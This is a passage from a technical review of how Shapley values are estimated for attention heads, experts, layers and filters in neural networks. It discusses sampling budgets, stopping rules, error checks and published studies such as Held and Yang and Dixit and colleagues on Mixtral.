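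The coefficients also have no meaningful total. Every sampled coalition has the same number of intact components, so adding a constant to all the coefficients and lowering the intercept to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The data determine only the differences between coefficients, so a coefficient's sign alone doesn't show whether a component helps or harms.

These differences are enough for choosing a few components to remove. Shah and colleagues ranked components by how much their coefficients differed between examples whose predictions the researchers wanted to change and other examples. Zeroing 8 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing overall accuracy. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, zeroing 26 components raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall test accuracy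 by 5%.

Witter and colleagues' estimator works for any weighting of the coalition sizes, so it could provide an option between COAR and full Shapley values. Held and Yang's truncated walks estimate an average with one such weighting, which counts only coalitions with at least half of the heads. For Inception-v3, a similar average could cover only coalitions with at least 90% of the filters. Every evaluation would then use a working network, and the coefficients would have a definite scale, but the average would still undervalue redundant filters.

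## Estimating the values of heads and experts in language models

Most of the methods described so far come from work on image classifiers or on a model's input features. Researchers have applied only the simpler ones to language models, mainly to attention heads, experts and whole layers. A model usually has tens or hundreds of these, not thousands, so the same amount of computation allows far more samples of each. Even so, few of the studies report how accurate their estimates are.

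### Shapley Head Pruning

Held and Yang looked for heads that harm a multilingual model. They trained XLM-R Base on English data only, for two tasks. In the first, XNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second is part-of-speech tagging. They then estimated the values of the 144 heads separately for each language (15 for XNLI and 13 for tagging), using accuracy on 512 examples as the score.

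Held and Yang's walks stop once fewer than half of the heads remain, and a bandit rule reduces the sampling further. Neuron Shapley's rule compares each filter's value with the 100th-largest value, whereas Held and Yang compare each head's value with zero. They stop sampling a head once the lower end of its empirical Bernstein interval is positive, because the head is then unlikely to be harmful. At the end, they remove every head whose interval has a negative upper end. A head whose value is zero or less should never meet the stopping rule, so a run also needs a limit on the number of samples.

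Proving that a head is harmful takes many samples. With Held and Yang's settings of $R=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the range term after $t$ samples is $3\ln(30)/t\approx10.2/t$. A head with a value of −0.005, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, can't have a negative upper bound until this term falls below 0.005. That takes 2,041 samples even if the head's contribution never varies. The table assumes that the estimate equals the true value. It lists about twice as many walks as samples because each walk measures only 73 of the 144 heads.

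| Head's value | Samples, no variation | Samples, standard deviation 0.02 | Walks, standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 511 | 573 | 1,130 |
| −0.01 | 1,021 | 1,202 | 2,370 |
| −0.005 | 2,041 | 2,570 | 5,070 |
| −0.0025 | 4,082 | 5,650 | 11,150 |

Using $R=2$, the full range of a change in accuracy, would double the numbers in the second column.

Held and Yang report a compute budget of $3.27\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, about 98 times as many as ranking heads by gradients takes, and a running time of several days on one GPU. These figures are hard to reconcile. XLM-R Base has about 85 million weights outside its word embeddings, so one evaluation on 512 examples of 50 word fragments each takes about 4.4 trillion operations. The stated total would then allow about 7,500 evaluations, or 100 truncated walks. Each head would get about 50 samples, and the range term would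 still be 0.2, far too large to prove that any of these heads is harmful. Three days at 4.5 trillion operations per second, a third of the card's peak speed, would allow about 3,600 walks and reduce the range term to 0.0056. The running time is therefore more believable, provided it refers to one language and one task.

On XNLI, pruning four heads raised accuracy in English from 84.1% to 85.1%, and pruning nine raised it in Chinese from 73.5% to 77.2%. Accuracy rose by 1.59 points on average over the 15 languages, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of them. Held and Yang chose the heads on development examples and measured the gains on separate test sets of about 5,000 examples, so the improvement isn't an artefact of the selection. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in nearly every language.

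The paper's headline gain of 24.7% is relative and comes from Chinese part-of-speech tagging, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, or 12.4 points. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so about 5 of the 12.4 points didn't depend on knowing which heads were harmful. Only six of the 13 languages improved on this task, and the method found no harmful heads in the other seven.

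Much of the benefit on XNLI may come from removing a single head. The fifth head of layer six had one of the two most negative values in every language except Swahili, where its value was positive. When Held and Yang removed the four heads they had selected for English, most other languages gained about as much as they had from their own selections. Removing the same number of heads by the gradient ranking did just as well in two of the 15 languages, giving 71.5% in Hindi and 77.2% in Chinese.

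The advantage over gradients is largest when about half of the heads are gone. With 44% of heads left, the Shapley ranking gave accuracy 12.2 points higher than the gradient ranking. Averaged over all levels of pruning, the advantage was only 0.6 points, which is small given that the Shapley ranking took 98 times as much computation. The better reason to use Shapley values here is that their sign indicates how many heads to remove, whereas gradient magnitudes only rank the heads.

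Three separate runs found the same negative heads, and the values had high rank correlations across all languages except Swahili. Each language has its own random walks, so the agreement between languages is further evidence that sampling permutations added little noise. It is weaker evidence that the choice of examples added little noise, because XNLI's sentences are translations of one another and an unrepresentative set in English would be just as unrepresentative in French.

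### Heads and grammar

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same estimator to ask whether related grammatical rules depend on the same heads. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two English models with 144 heads each. Their data came from BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones across 67 constructions. They trained a small add-on to each model to pick the grammatical sentence, then estimated every head's value separately for each construction, giving 67 games per model.

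The settings match Held and Yang's, including $R=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and the stop at half of the heads. The one change is that sampling of a head ends when its interval excludes zero on either side, so clearly harmful heads also stop being sampled. This rule establishes the sign of a head's value but guarantees little about its size. A head with an estimate of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 stops after about 245 samples, when its interval runs from 0 to 0.10. Its standard error is only about 0.003, so the estimate is much more precise than the interval suggests.

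The choice of examples is a larger source of error. Fekete and Bjerva used 100 sentence pairs per construction. If a head's value varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of a fixed set, the typical error from this choice is 0.01. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the values of the 144 heads add up to at most 0.5, or 0.0035 each on average. The error could therefore be larger than the value for most heads, but the few most important heads would still stand out.

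Fekete and Bjerva grouped the constructions by the similarity of their 144 values, using a standard algorithm that starts from random groups. Six of the ten groups had a close counterpart in the other model. They repeated the grouping 100 times and measured how well each repetition matched the published groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. RoBERTa scored 0.77 and BERT 0.50, compared with about 0.28 for random groups. They conclude that the runs don't differ significantly, but 0.50 is low for repetitions that all use the same Shapley values, and slightly lower than the 0.53 that RoBERTa's groups scored against BERT's. None of these scores tests the Shapley estimates themselves, which would require new permutations or new sentences.

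The pruning test is more convincing. For each construction, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten highest-valued heads from BERT and measured the effect on the other constructions. In three of the six groups, accuracy fell significantly more for constructions in the same group than for those outside it. Only two of 125 randomly formed groups showed such a difference. This is good evidence that some grammatical rules share important heads. The test also depends only on the top ten heads, which the sampling estimates best. The other three groups, including those for quantifiers and for restrictions on moving words out of a clause, showed no significant difference.

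### From lesion studies to the experts of Mixtral

Neuroscientists used Shapley values to locate functions in nervous systems long before anyone applied them to language models. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, which infers each element's contribution from experiments that disable several elements at once. The paper demonstrated the method on a model of a neural system and on data from reversible deactivation experiments. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with multiple ones by disabling the nodes and links of a small network that plays an arcade game.

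Medical researchers still use the method. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* treats 150 brain areas as players, plus one more for the rest of the brain. Its coalitions depend on which areas each patient's stroke damaged. A researcher with a trained network can instead evaluate any coalition, so the sampling can follow the Shapley weights exactly.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to two of them. The 256 experts are the players in the game. The score was performance on nine small tasks, which together used fewer than 200 prompts. Three tasks covered different kinds of arithmetic, five each covered identifying one language, and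 one covered naming capital cities.

The estimator was plain permutation sampling with 1,000 random orders. Going through every order in full would take 257,000 evaluations. The run took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, or about three seconds per evaluation, with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits to save time.

Dixit and colleagues discuss the experts' values without giving standard errors, which they could have computed without further evaluations. With 1,000 independent orders, an expert whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.0016. The average expert's value is at most 0.004 if the score can rise by at most 1, so the run could identify the dominant experts but not reliably rank ordinary ones. The small tasks add an error that sampling more orders doesn't reduce. With 15 sentences per language, one changed answer moves the score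 by 0.067.

One expert in the second layer stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then tested the values for arithmetic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model scores about 65%:

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
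| Lowest-valued 1 | slight rise |
| Lowest-valued 5 | fall of 4% on average |
| Lowest-valued 70 | fall of 14% |
| One high-valued expert | about the same fall as the lowest 70 |
| Highest-valued 40 | fall to zero |

The contrast between the two ends of the ranking is strong evidence that the values identify the experts the model depends on. The fall after removing only five low-valued experts suggests that the bottom of the ranking is less reliable, though it may also have occurred because some experts matter for word problems but not for adding and multiplying bare numbers.

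The Shapley values also depend on what the router does when an expert is missing, because each routing rule defines a different game. Dixit and colleagues describe ablation as leaving out the expert's contribution. If the router can still choose missing experts, then with half of them gone, about a quarter of tokens get no expert output in a given layer, and each token gets none in about eight of the 32 layers. If the router picks the next-best expert instead, a model with half its experts removed works much better, and each expert has more substitutes.

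*SHAPE* (2026) scores experts without ablation, using how often the router selects them together on a set of sample texts. An expert scores lower if the experts that usually accompany it are often active without it. The method can't detect when an expert that the router often selects makes the answers worse. The paper states that its formula isn't meant to recover exact Shapley values.

### Interactions among heads in Llama 3.1

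In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They took three layers at a time, treating the 96 heads as the players in a game and leaving the rest of the model intact. They scored each subset of heads by the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. For each group of layers, they evaluated 5,000 random subsets, which took 1.7 seconds per subset on one H100 GPU, or about 2.5 hours per group. They fitted decision trees to the scores and used them to decide which heads to remove.

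On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen this way left the model more accurate than those chosen by an additive regression or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This held in early, middle and late layers. With so few questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the consistency of the result is stronger evidence than the size of any single gap. Heads in the same layer interacted more strongly in later layers, where an additive formula would fit less well.

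Butler and colleagues report pruning accuracy for the heads, not Shapley values, but their paper gives a formula that would convert one into the other. It describes the value function by a coefficient for every set $T$ of components:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}V(S),\qquad \phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\|T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the small game, E alone has a coefficient of −1/4, while A alone, B alone and the pair of A and B each have −1/8. A's Shapley value is therefore $-2\times(-1/8)=1/4$, as before. The pair's coefficient doesn't contribute because the pair has an even number of members, which is also why reversed walks give exact values when components interact only in pairs.

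The data from this experiment would still be a weak basis for estimating Shapley values. The experiment keeps each head with probability one half, so nearly all subsets contain between 33 and 63 of the 96 heads. Those sizes account for only about a third of the Shapley weight, and the trees would have to extrapolate to the rest.

Butler and colleagues also use an unusual ablation. They set the missing heads to zero and scale up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, so removing half of the heads doubles the outputs of the others. A head that always outputs zero could then have a nonzero value, because removing it amplifies the others. The scaling factor is undefined when a layer has no heads left, which almost never happens with random subsets but happens in every complete permutation walk.

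Estimating Shapley values for the whole model looks feasible. At 1.7 seconds per evaluation, 1,000 complete walks over the 1,024 heads would take about 20 days on one GPU, roughly twice as long as Dixit and colleagues spent on Mixtral.

A smaller experiment shows that a single value per head can hide how the head interacts with others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures the interactions between ten heads of GPT-2 small and averages them over five random seeds. One head in layer five belongs to both the most cooperative pair and the most redundant pair. Its synergy minus redundancy is +0.193 with a head in layer seven and −0.226 with one in layer three. A Shapley value sums these effects, so a head with strong interactions of both kinds can look like one with none.

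### Whole layers and MLP neurons

Treating whole layers as the players makes the game much smaller. A walk through 32 layers takes 33 evaluations, so 1,000 walks take about as many evaluations as 32 walks over the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1. Most studies that estimate the values of layers aim to compress a model by removing the least valuable layers or shrinking them the most.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) treats each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a player. It combines truncation with sampling of neighbouring layers and removes at most four layers at a time. In a model with 64 such layers, the sampled coalitions would have only 6% of the Shapley weight, so the scores are closer to the effects of removing one layer at a time than to Shapley values. According to the paper, the method overestimates the values because it leaves out many contributions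 near zero.

Two other studies score a coalition of layers by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 divided by the perplexity. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. These scores differ only by a constant factor, so they should rank layers identically on the same model and data. Perplexity, like the F1 score, is not an average over examples, so sampling a new batch for each walk would add a bias.

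According to the 2025 paper, exact values for 32 layers require $32\times2^{32}$ evaluations. Storing each score and reusing it for every layer reduces this to $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, which is still too many. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* samples random sets of layers, with a fixed number of sets for each chosen size, and trains a second model to predict the scores of other sets. The second model's errors pass into the layer values unless further real evaluations correct them.

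*All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses layer values to decide how much to compress each layer. It shrinks the inner dimension of layers outside the coalition but keeps them in the network. Even the empty coalition is therefore a complete, though degraded, model, which reduces the problem of measuring contributions in a network that no longer works. The values measure only how much a layer loses from compression, rather than its total contribution.

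In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) use game theory to look for stable groups of MLP neurons, the individual neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers. Removing the neurons in a group together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing them separately. The method does not compute a Shapley value for each neuron.

### The largest games so far

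Some studies score more heads than these, but not by estimating Shapley values from ablation. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks 1,152 heads of a model that passes information to another model. It zeroes a random set of about 5% of the heads, measures accuracy on 100 examples, and repeats this for 200 sets, so each head is zeroed about ten times. With fewer measurements than heads, ordinary regression has no unique solution, so the paper uses Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This can work if few heads matter, and the paper calls the result a ranking heuristic. Bouchaffra scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama, but from attention patterns alone.

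The largest language-model game with published Shapley estimates from ablation is apparently Mixtral's, with 256 experts. The largest with a reported measure of uncertainty appears to be the game of 144 heads. Held and Yang studied this game using Bernstein intervals, as did Fekete and Bjerva. Only Held and Yang repeated the whole estimation. Games for image networks have been much larger, up to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, but Ghorbani and Zou's intervals for that network were too narrow to provide the stated confidence.

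## Measuring the remaining error and setting a budget

A researcher can use a short pilot run to work out how many permutation walks a study needs. Some checks that take little compute show how far to trust the results, and a reviewer can ask for them even after the study is finished.

### From a pilot run to a budget

With complete permutation walks, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run about 50 walks and compute the standard deviation $s_i$ of each component's marginal contributions.
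2. Choose a half-width $w$ for the 95% confidence interval, which is the distance from the estimate to either end.
3. Take the largest $s_i$ and compute the number of walks, $M=(1.96\,s_i/w)^2$. Multiply by $n+1$ to get evaluations, and by the number of examples per evaluation to get forward passes.

Every walk measures every component, so the noisiest component determines $M$. A standard deviation of 0.03 and a half-width of 0.001 give $M=58.8^2\approx3{,}460$ walks. For 144 heads, these walks take about 500,000 evaluations, or 257 million forward passes if each evaluation uses 512 examples. The pilot takes only 7,250 evaluations.

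The number of walks doesn't depend on the number of heads, but the length of each walk does. With the same standard deviation, a model with 1,024 heads needs about seven times as many evaluations:

| Half-width | Walks | Evaluations, 144 heads | Evaluations, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,460 | 501,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.002 | 865 | 125,000 | 887,000 |
| 0.005 | 139 | 20,000 | 142,000 |
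| 0.01 | 35 | 5,100 | 36,000 |

Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds per evaluation for Llama 3.1. At that speed, with 1,024 heads and one GPU, the top row would take about 70 days and the third row less than three days.

A half-width of 0.001 is also less useful in the larger model. If accuracy can rise by at most 1, the average value of 1,024 heads is at most 0.001, so the interval for an average head would include zero. To stay in proportion to the average value, the half-width would have to shrink about sevenfold. Even if the variance also fell sevenfold, the study would need about 25 million evaluations, 50 times as many as for 144 heads.

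The 95% confidence level applies to each head separately, so about seven of the 144 intervals will miss their true values. Covering all 144 true values at once with 95% probability requires replacing 1.96 with 3.58, which raises the number of walks to about 11,500.

If the contributions are roughly normal, a pilot of 50 walks measures their standard deviation to within about 10%, so the budget is accurate to about 20%. The pilot can badly underestimate the standard deviation for a head like the earlier one, which contributes in only one order out of a hundred. Such a head has a 61% chance of contributing nothing in the pilot, and 50 zeros are compatible with a contribution in up to 6% of orders. If a head's standard deviation is below the median for all heads, a sensible precaution is to use at least the median instead.

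Smaller batches can save more computation than a looser tolerance. Suppose a head changes 5% of answers, half in each direction, and each walk uses new examples. Reducing the examples per evaluation from 512 to 64 raises the number of walks needed for the same half-width from about 3,800 to about 6,500, but reduces the number of forward passes from 285 million to 60 million.

### What a top-k goal saves

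A top-10 list depends only on which heads rank above the cutoff. Suppose the 10th and 11th heads differ by 0.005, their contributions are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference has a standard deviation of $0.03\sqrt2\approx0.042$, so separating the two heads with 95% confidence takes $(1.96\times0.03\sqrt2/0.005)^2\approx277$ walks. For 144 heads, that is about 40,000 evaluations, roughly a twelfth of the number needed to estimate every value to within 0.001.

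Dropping the clear cases saves more in a larger model. With 1,024 heads, 277 full rounds of CMCS would take 284,000 evaluations. If only 50 heads were still undecided after 100 rounds, measuring just those heads in the remaining 177 rounds would reduce the total to about 112,000.

All of this depends on the gap between the values of the 10th and 11th heads. If it were less than 0.0014, separating the two heads would take more walks than estimating every value to within 0.001. The pilot gives a rough estimate of the gap, but it is most likely to misorder heads near the cutoff.

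### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$, such as 1%, of the range from the smallest to the largest estimate. They developed the rule for regression, but it also works for permutation walks. The forecast number of samples is

$$\hat M=\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i s_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

A standard deviation of 0.03 and values from −0.01 to 0.05 give a forecast of 2,500 walks. In Covert and Lee's tests, forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate with more samples.

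One dominant component can make this rule too lenient. If the largest value were 0.29 instead of 0.05, the forecast would fall to 100 walks. The standard error would then be 0.003, about half the average head's value in XLM-R. A fixed half-width avoids this problem.

Judging convergence by eye is riskier, because each new sample has less weight in a running average and so tends to change it less. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) stops sampling when a plot of the changes between successive checkpoints "visibly flattens out". With a standard deviation of 0.03 per walk, the estimate after 1,000 walks has a standard error of about 0.001, but it typically changes by only 0.0001 over the last ten walks. More frequent checkpoints would make the curve look flatter without improving the estimate.

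### Independent runs and half-samples

The simplest check on variance is to repeat the estimation with a different random seed. Splitting one run's walks into two halves gives similar information without more evaluations. The halves must be independent, so each walk and its reverse have to stay in the same half. A bandit search needs separate runs because its early results determine what it samples later.

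If $r_h$ is the correlation between the values from the two halves, the expected correlation between two runs of the full length is

$$r=\frac{2r_h}{1+r_h}$$

A correlation of 0.90 between halves corresponds to about 0.95 between full runs, so noise accounts for about 5% of the variance in the estimates across components. This conversion is for ordinary correlation and is only approximate for rank correlation.

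Top-k overlap, the number of components in the top $k$ of both runs, should accompany the correlation. Thousands of near-zero filters in random order can lower the rank correlation even when the top ten are reliable, and a high correlation can hide disagreement near rank $k$. Two random lists of ten heads out of 144 would share 0.7 heads on average, so an overlap of seven is far better than chance but still leaves three of the ten places uncertain.

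Neither check can detect truncation bias. If every run has the same bias $b$, two runs with random errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ give $\phi+b+e_1$ and $\phi+b+e_2$. Their difference is $e_1-e_2$, so the bias cancels. In the earlier example of a redundant pair among many heads, stopping each walk halfway and counting the skipped contributions as zero gives A an average estimate of 1/16 instead of 1/4. Two runs of 10,000 truncated walks would typically differ by about 0.002, although both would be about 0.19 too low.

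Detecting this bias requires some complete walks. One hundred would estimate A's value with a standard error of 0.025, so the discrepancy of 0.19 would be obvious. Smaller biases require more walks.

A fixed set of examples causes the same problem. Held and Yang's three matching runs, for instance, appear to share the same 512 examples and the same stopping rule. Changing the examples while keeping the permutations fixed, and then doing the reverse, would isolate the effect of each.

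*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) separated two similar sources of variance, the choice of games and the sampling of permutations within each game. The game is random when the players' data are uncertain, so the method samples several games and estimates the values in each one. Increasing the permutations per game from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of the average estimates by 40% to 90%. The reduction would be 90% if permutation sampling were the only source of variance. A 40% reduction implies that permutation sampling caused about 44% of the initial variance and the choice of games caused the rest.

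A bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which values the passages given to a language model, also includes both kinds of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of every player's estimate is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}+2\epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of a marginal contribution and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any coalition's score. More permutations reduce only the first term. For 144 heads, 3,460 walks, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that term is 0.07, so the half-width of 0.001 in the budget depends on the normal approximation and is far from a worst-case guarantee.

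### Published measurements of stability

Few papers report how stable their scores for network components are across random seeds. *ShapLoRA* (2026) reports this for a related case, Shapley-inspired scores computed by randomly masking parts of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen language model. Across three seeds, the rank correlations were 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99, so random masking added little noise to the ranking, though this doesn't show that the scores are close to true Shapley values. Fekete and Bjerva describe their attention-head values as low-variance and see only a slight chance that sampling and truncation affected them, but they don't report repeated estimates of the values.

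There is more evidence for models' input features. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) ran permutation sampling repeatedly and found that its measure of instability was usually below 0.1 with more than 1,000 samples. The measure is averaged over all the variables of 20 inputs, so individual values may have been less stable.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, found that estimates were much less stable for the words and word fragments in texts that BERT classified. They used five seeds on 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI. The overlap columns give the average number of top-five inputs that two runs shared.

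| Method | Yelp rank correlation | Yelp top-5 overlap | MNLI rank correlation | MNLI top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 permutations | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

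Permutation sampling took about 1.5 times as long as KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, so the last two rows compare the methods at different budgets. On Yelp, permutation sampling had a higher rank correlation but a lower top-five overlap, so it is worth reporting both metrics.

The mean squared difference between runs was a poor guide to stability. For KernelSHAP with 25 samples on Yelp, it rounded to zero even though the rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. One likely explanation is that 25 coalitions are too few to determine the values for a longer text, so the regression software returned values close to zero on every run. A mean squared error therefore needs to be compared with the size of the values.

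### The gap at the k-th place

A top-k list is reliable only if the gap between the $k$-th and next estimates is large compared with its standard error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests for this that account for the researcher choosing the leaders after seeing the estimates. If the two estimates at the border have equal standard errors $s$, the p-value for that pair simplifies to

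$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\phi_{(k)}-\hat\phi_{(k+1)}}{s\sqrt2}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For $p\le0.05$, the gap must be at least $2.8s$. After 3,460 walks with a standard deviation of 0.03, $s$ is about 0.0005, so the gap must be at least 0.0014.

The test assumes that the estimates are independent. Goldwasser and Hooker found it somewhat conservative in their experiments, but it is too lenient for components that substitute for each other and are measured in the same permutation walks, because the difference between their estimates varies more than it would under independence. A researcher can avoid this problem by recording the difference between the two contributions in every walk and computing the standard error of the mean difference from those values.

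Repeated checks make errors more likely, as in the bandit searches, so the researcher should either fix the number of walks in advance and test once, or use a sequential test. Goldwasser and Hooker's sequential version continues until a likelihood ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the permitted rates of false positives and false negatives. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the threshold is 16.

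No amount of sampling can correctly order two components that have exactly the same value. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) notes this about two data sources with equal Shapley values. A study can at best report such components as tied.

### Selection error

The largest estimates are usually too high, because a component is more likely to reach the top of the list when its random error is positive. This happens even if every confidence interval has the correct coverage for a component chosen in advance.

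Suppose all 17,216 filters of a network were inert but their estimates had independent normal errors. On average, the largest estimate would be about four standard errors above zero, and the top 100 would average 2.8. A 95% interval around each of these 100 estimates would wrongly exclude zero. With 144 inert heads, the largest estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. After a 50-walk pilot with a standard deviation of 0.03, this error would be 0.011, nearly twice the average head's value in XLM-R.

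Choosing the components with one set of walks and estimating their values with another removes selection error from the new estimates. An inert component that was selected by chance will probably have a new estimate close to zero. The second set should also use new examples, because selection favours components that happen to help on the original ones. With CMCS, measuring only the 100 selected filters takes 101 evaluations per round instead of 17,217.

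### Checks with known answers

Checking the total of the values can reveal programming errors and credit lost to truncation, but not inaccurate individual values. The check is useless for KernelSHAP, which forces the total to be correct. In CMCS the total is correct only on average, so a gap between the total and its correct value suggests a mistake only if it is much larger than the standard error.

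Another check is to add artificial components that are not connected to anything. Their true values are zero, and adding them doesn't change the values of the real components. In a permutation walk, each one should contribute exactly zero every time. A nonzero contribution suggests that the two coalitions were evaluated on different examples or that an earlier ablation was still in effect. Regression gives the artificial components small nonzero values, and their spread shows how much noise to expect for an inert head. This check doesn't show how well the method handles redundancy.

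A small game with an exact answer is a stronger test. XLM-R has 12 heads per layer, so a researcher can keep the other 132 heads intact and evaluate all $2^{12}=4{,}096$ coalitions of one layer. This takes about as many evaluations as 28 walks over all 144 heads. The researcher can then store the scores in a table and run the estimator thousands of times without any more forward passes. The average error over these runs is the bias, and the spread of the estimates gives the variance.

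*Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* applied this check to a game with seven data sources and 128 coalitions. With 3,000 permutations, the largest error for any player had a median of 0.00086. The paper also ran a truncated estimator on the same game.

Testing a single layer leaves most of the network intact, so it cannot reproduce the collapse that happens late in a full walk. Repeating the test with half of the other heads ablated would cover some of those conditions and take another 4,096 evaluations. An artificial game with E, the redundant pair A and B, and 141 inert heads can test a stopping rule without a network. The correct values for E, A and B are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the estimates immediately show how the rule affects redundant heads.

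### Why removal tests are not enough

Many papers support their values by showing that removing the highest-valued components makes accuracy fall steeply. This is good evidence that the list contains important components, but the result depends only on the order of the components. The truncated estimates of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16 for E, A and B rank E first and A and B equal, as the true values do, so both sets of values produce the same removal curve even though A's estimate is only a quarter of its true value.

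A steep fall also provides little evidence about the components removed later, such as the filters ranked below the top 20 in Ghorbani and Zou's test on Inception-v3. To test whether a value is accurate, a researcher needs a fresh sample of the marginal contributions it averages.

Removal tests need random controls with the same number of components, and one random set may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated such a control with eight further seeds, keeping the number of heads removed from each layer the same. The results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points in the language model OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B they depended mainly on the seed. The paper recommends at least five seeds when the effect of random removal is large or has an unexpected sign. Held and Yang averaged results over ten randomly pruned networks.

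### Choosing an estimator

The right method depends on whether the study needs accurate values or only a ranking, and on how the network behaves when many components are missing. In the table, bias is the difference from the full Shapley value, and evaluation counts are for $n$ components.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Evaluations | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | None | None | $2^n$ | Up to about 15 components, and checking other methods |
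| Removing one component at a time | Large for redundant components | None from sampling | $n+1$ | Predicting the effect of one deletion |
| Complete permutation walks | None | $\sigma_i^2/M$ | $n+1$ per walk | Reference values with simple standard errors |
| Reversed pairs of walks | None | Usually lower than independent walks; zero if components interact only in pairs | $2(n+1)$ per pair | Default choice when complete walks are affordable |
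| Truncated walks | Undervalues redundant components | Often lower for the same computation | About a tenth to a half of a complete walk | Networks that fail early, or effects near the intact network |
| Truncated bandit search | Same as truncated walks | Lowest near the $k$-th place | Depends on the gap at the $k$-th place | Screening thousands of components |
| CMCS | None | Same as walks for values, often lower for differences | $n+1$ per full round | Ranking tens or hundreds of components |
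| Paired KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP | Usually small | Low if the score is nearly additive | Often $10n$ or more | Tens or hundreds of components in a network that declines gradually |
| Regression with a cross-fitted correction | None | Low if the fitted function is close to $V$ | Often $10n$ or more | Strong interactions, with enough data to fit them |
| COAR | Estimates a different quantity | Depends on the additive fit near the intact network | About $2n$ to $22n$ | Choosing a few of many thousands of components to remove |
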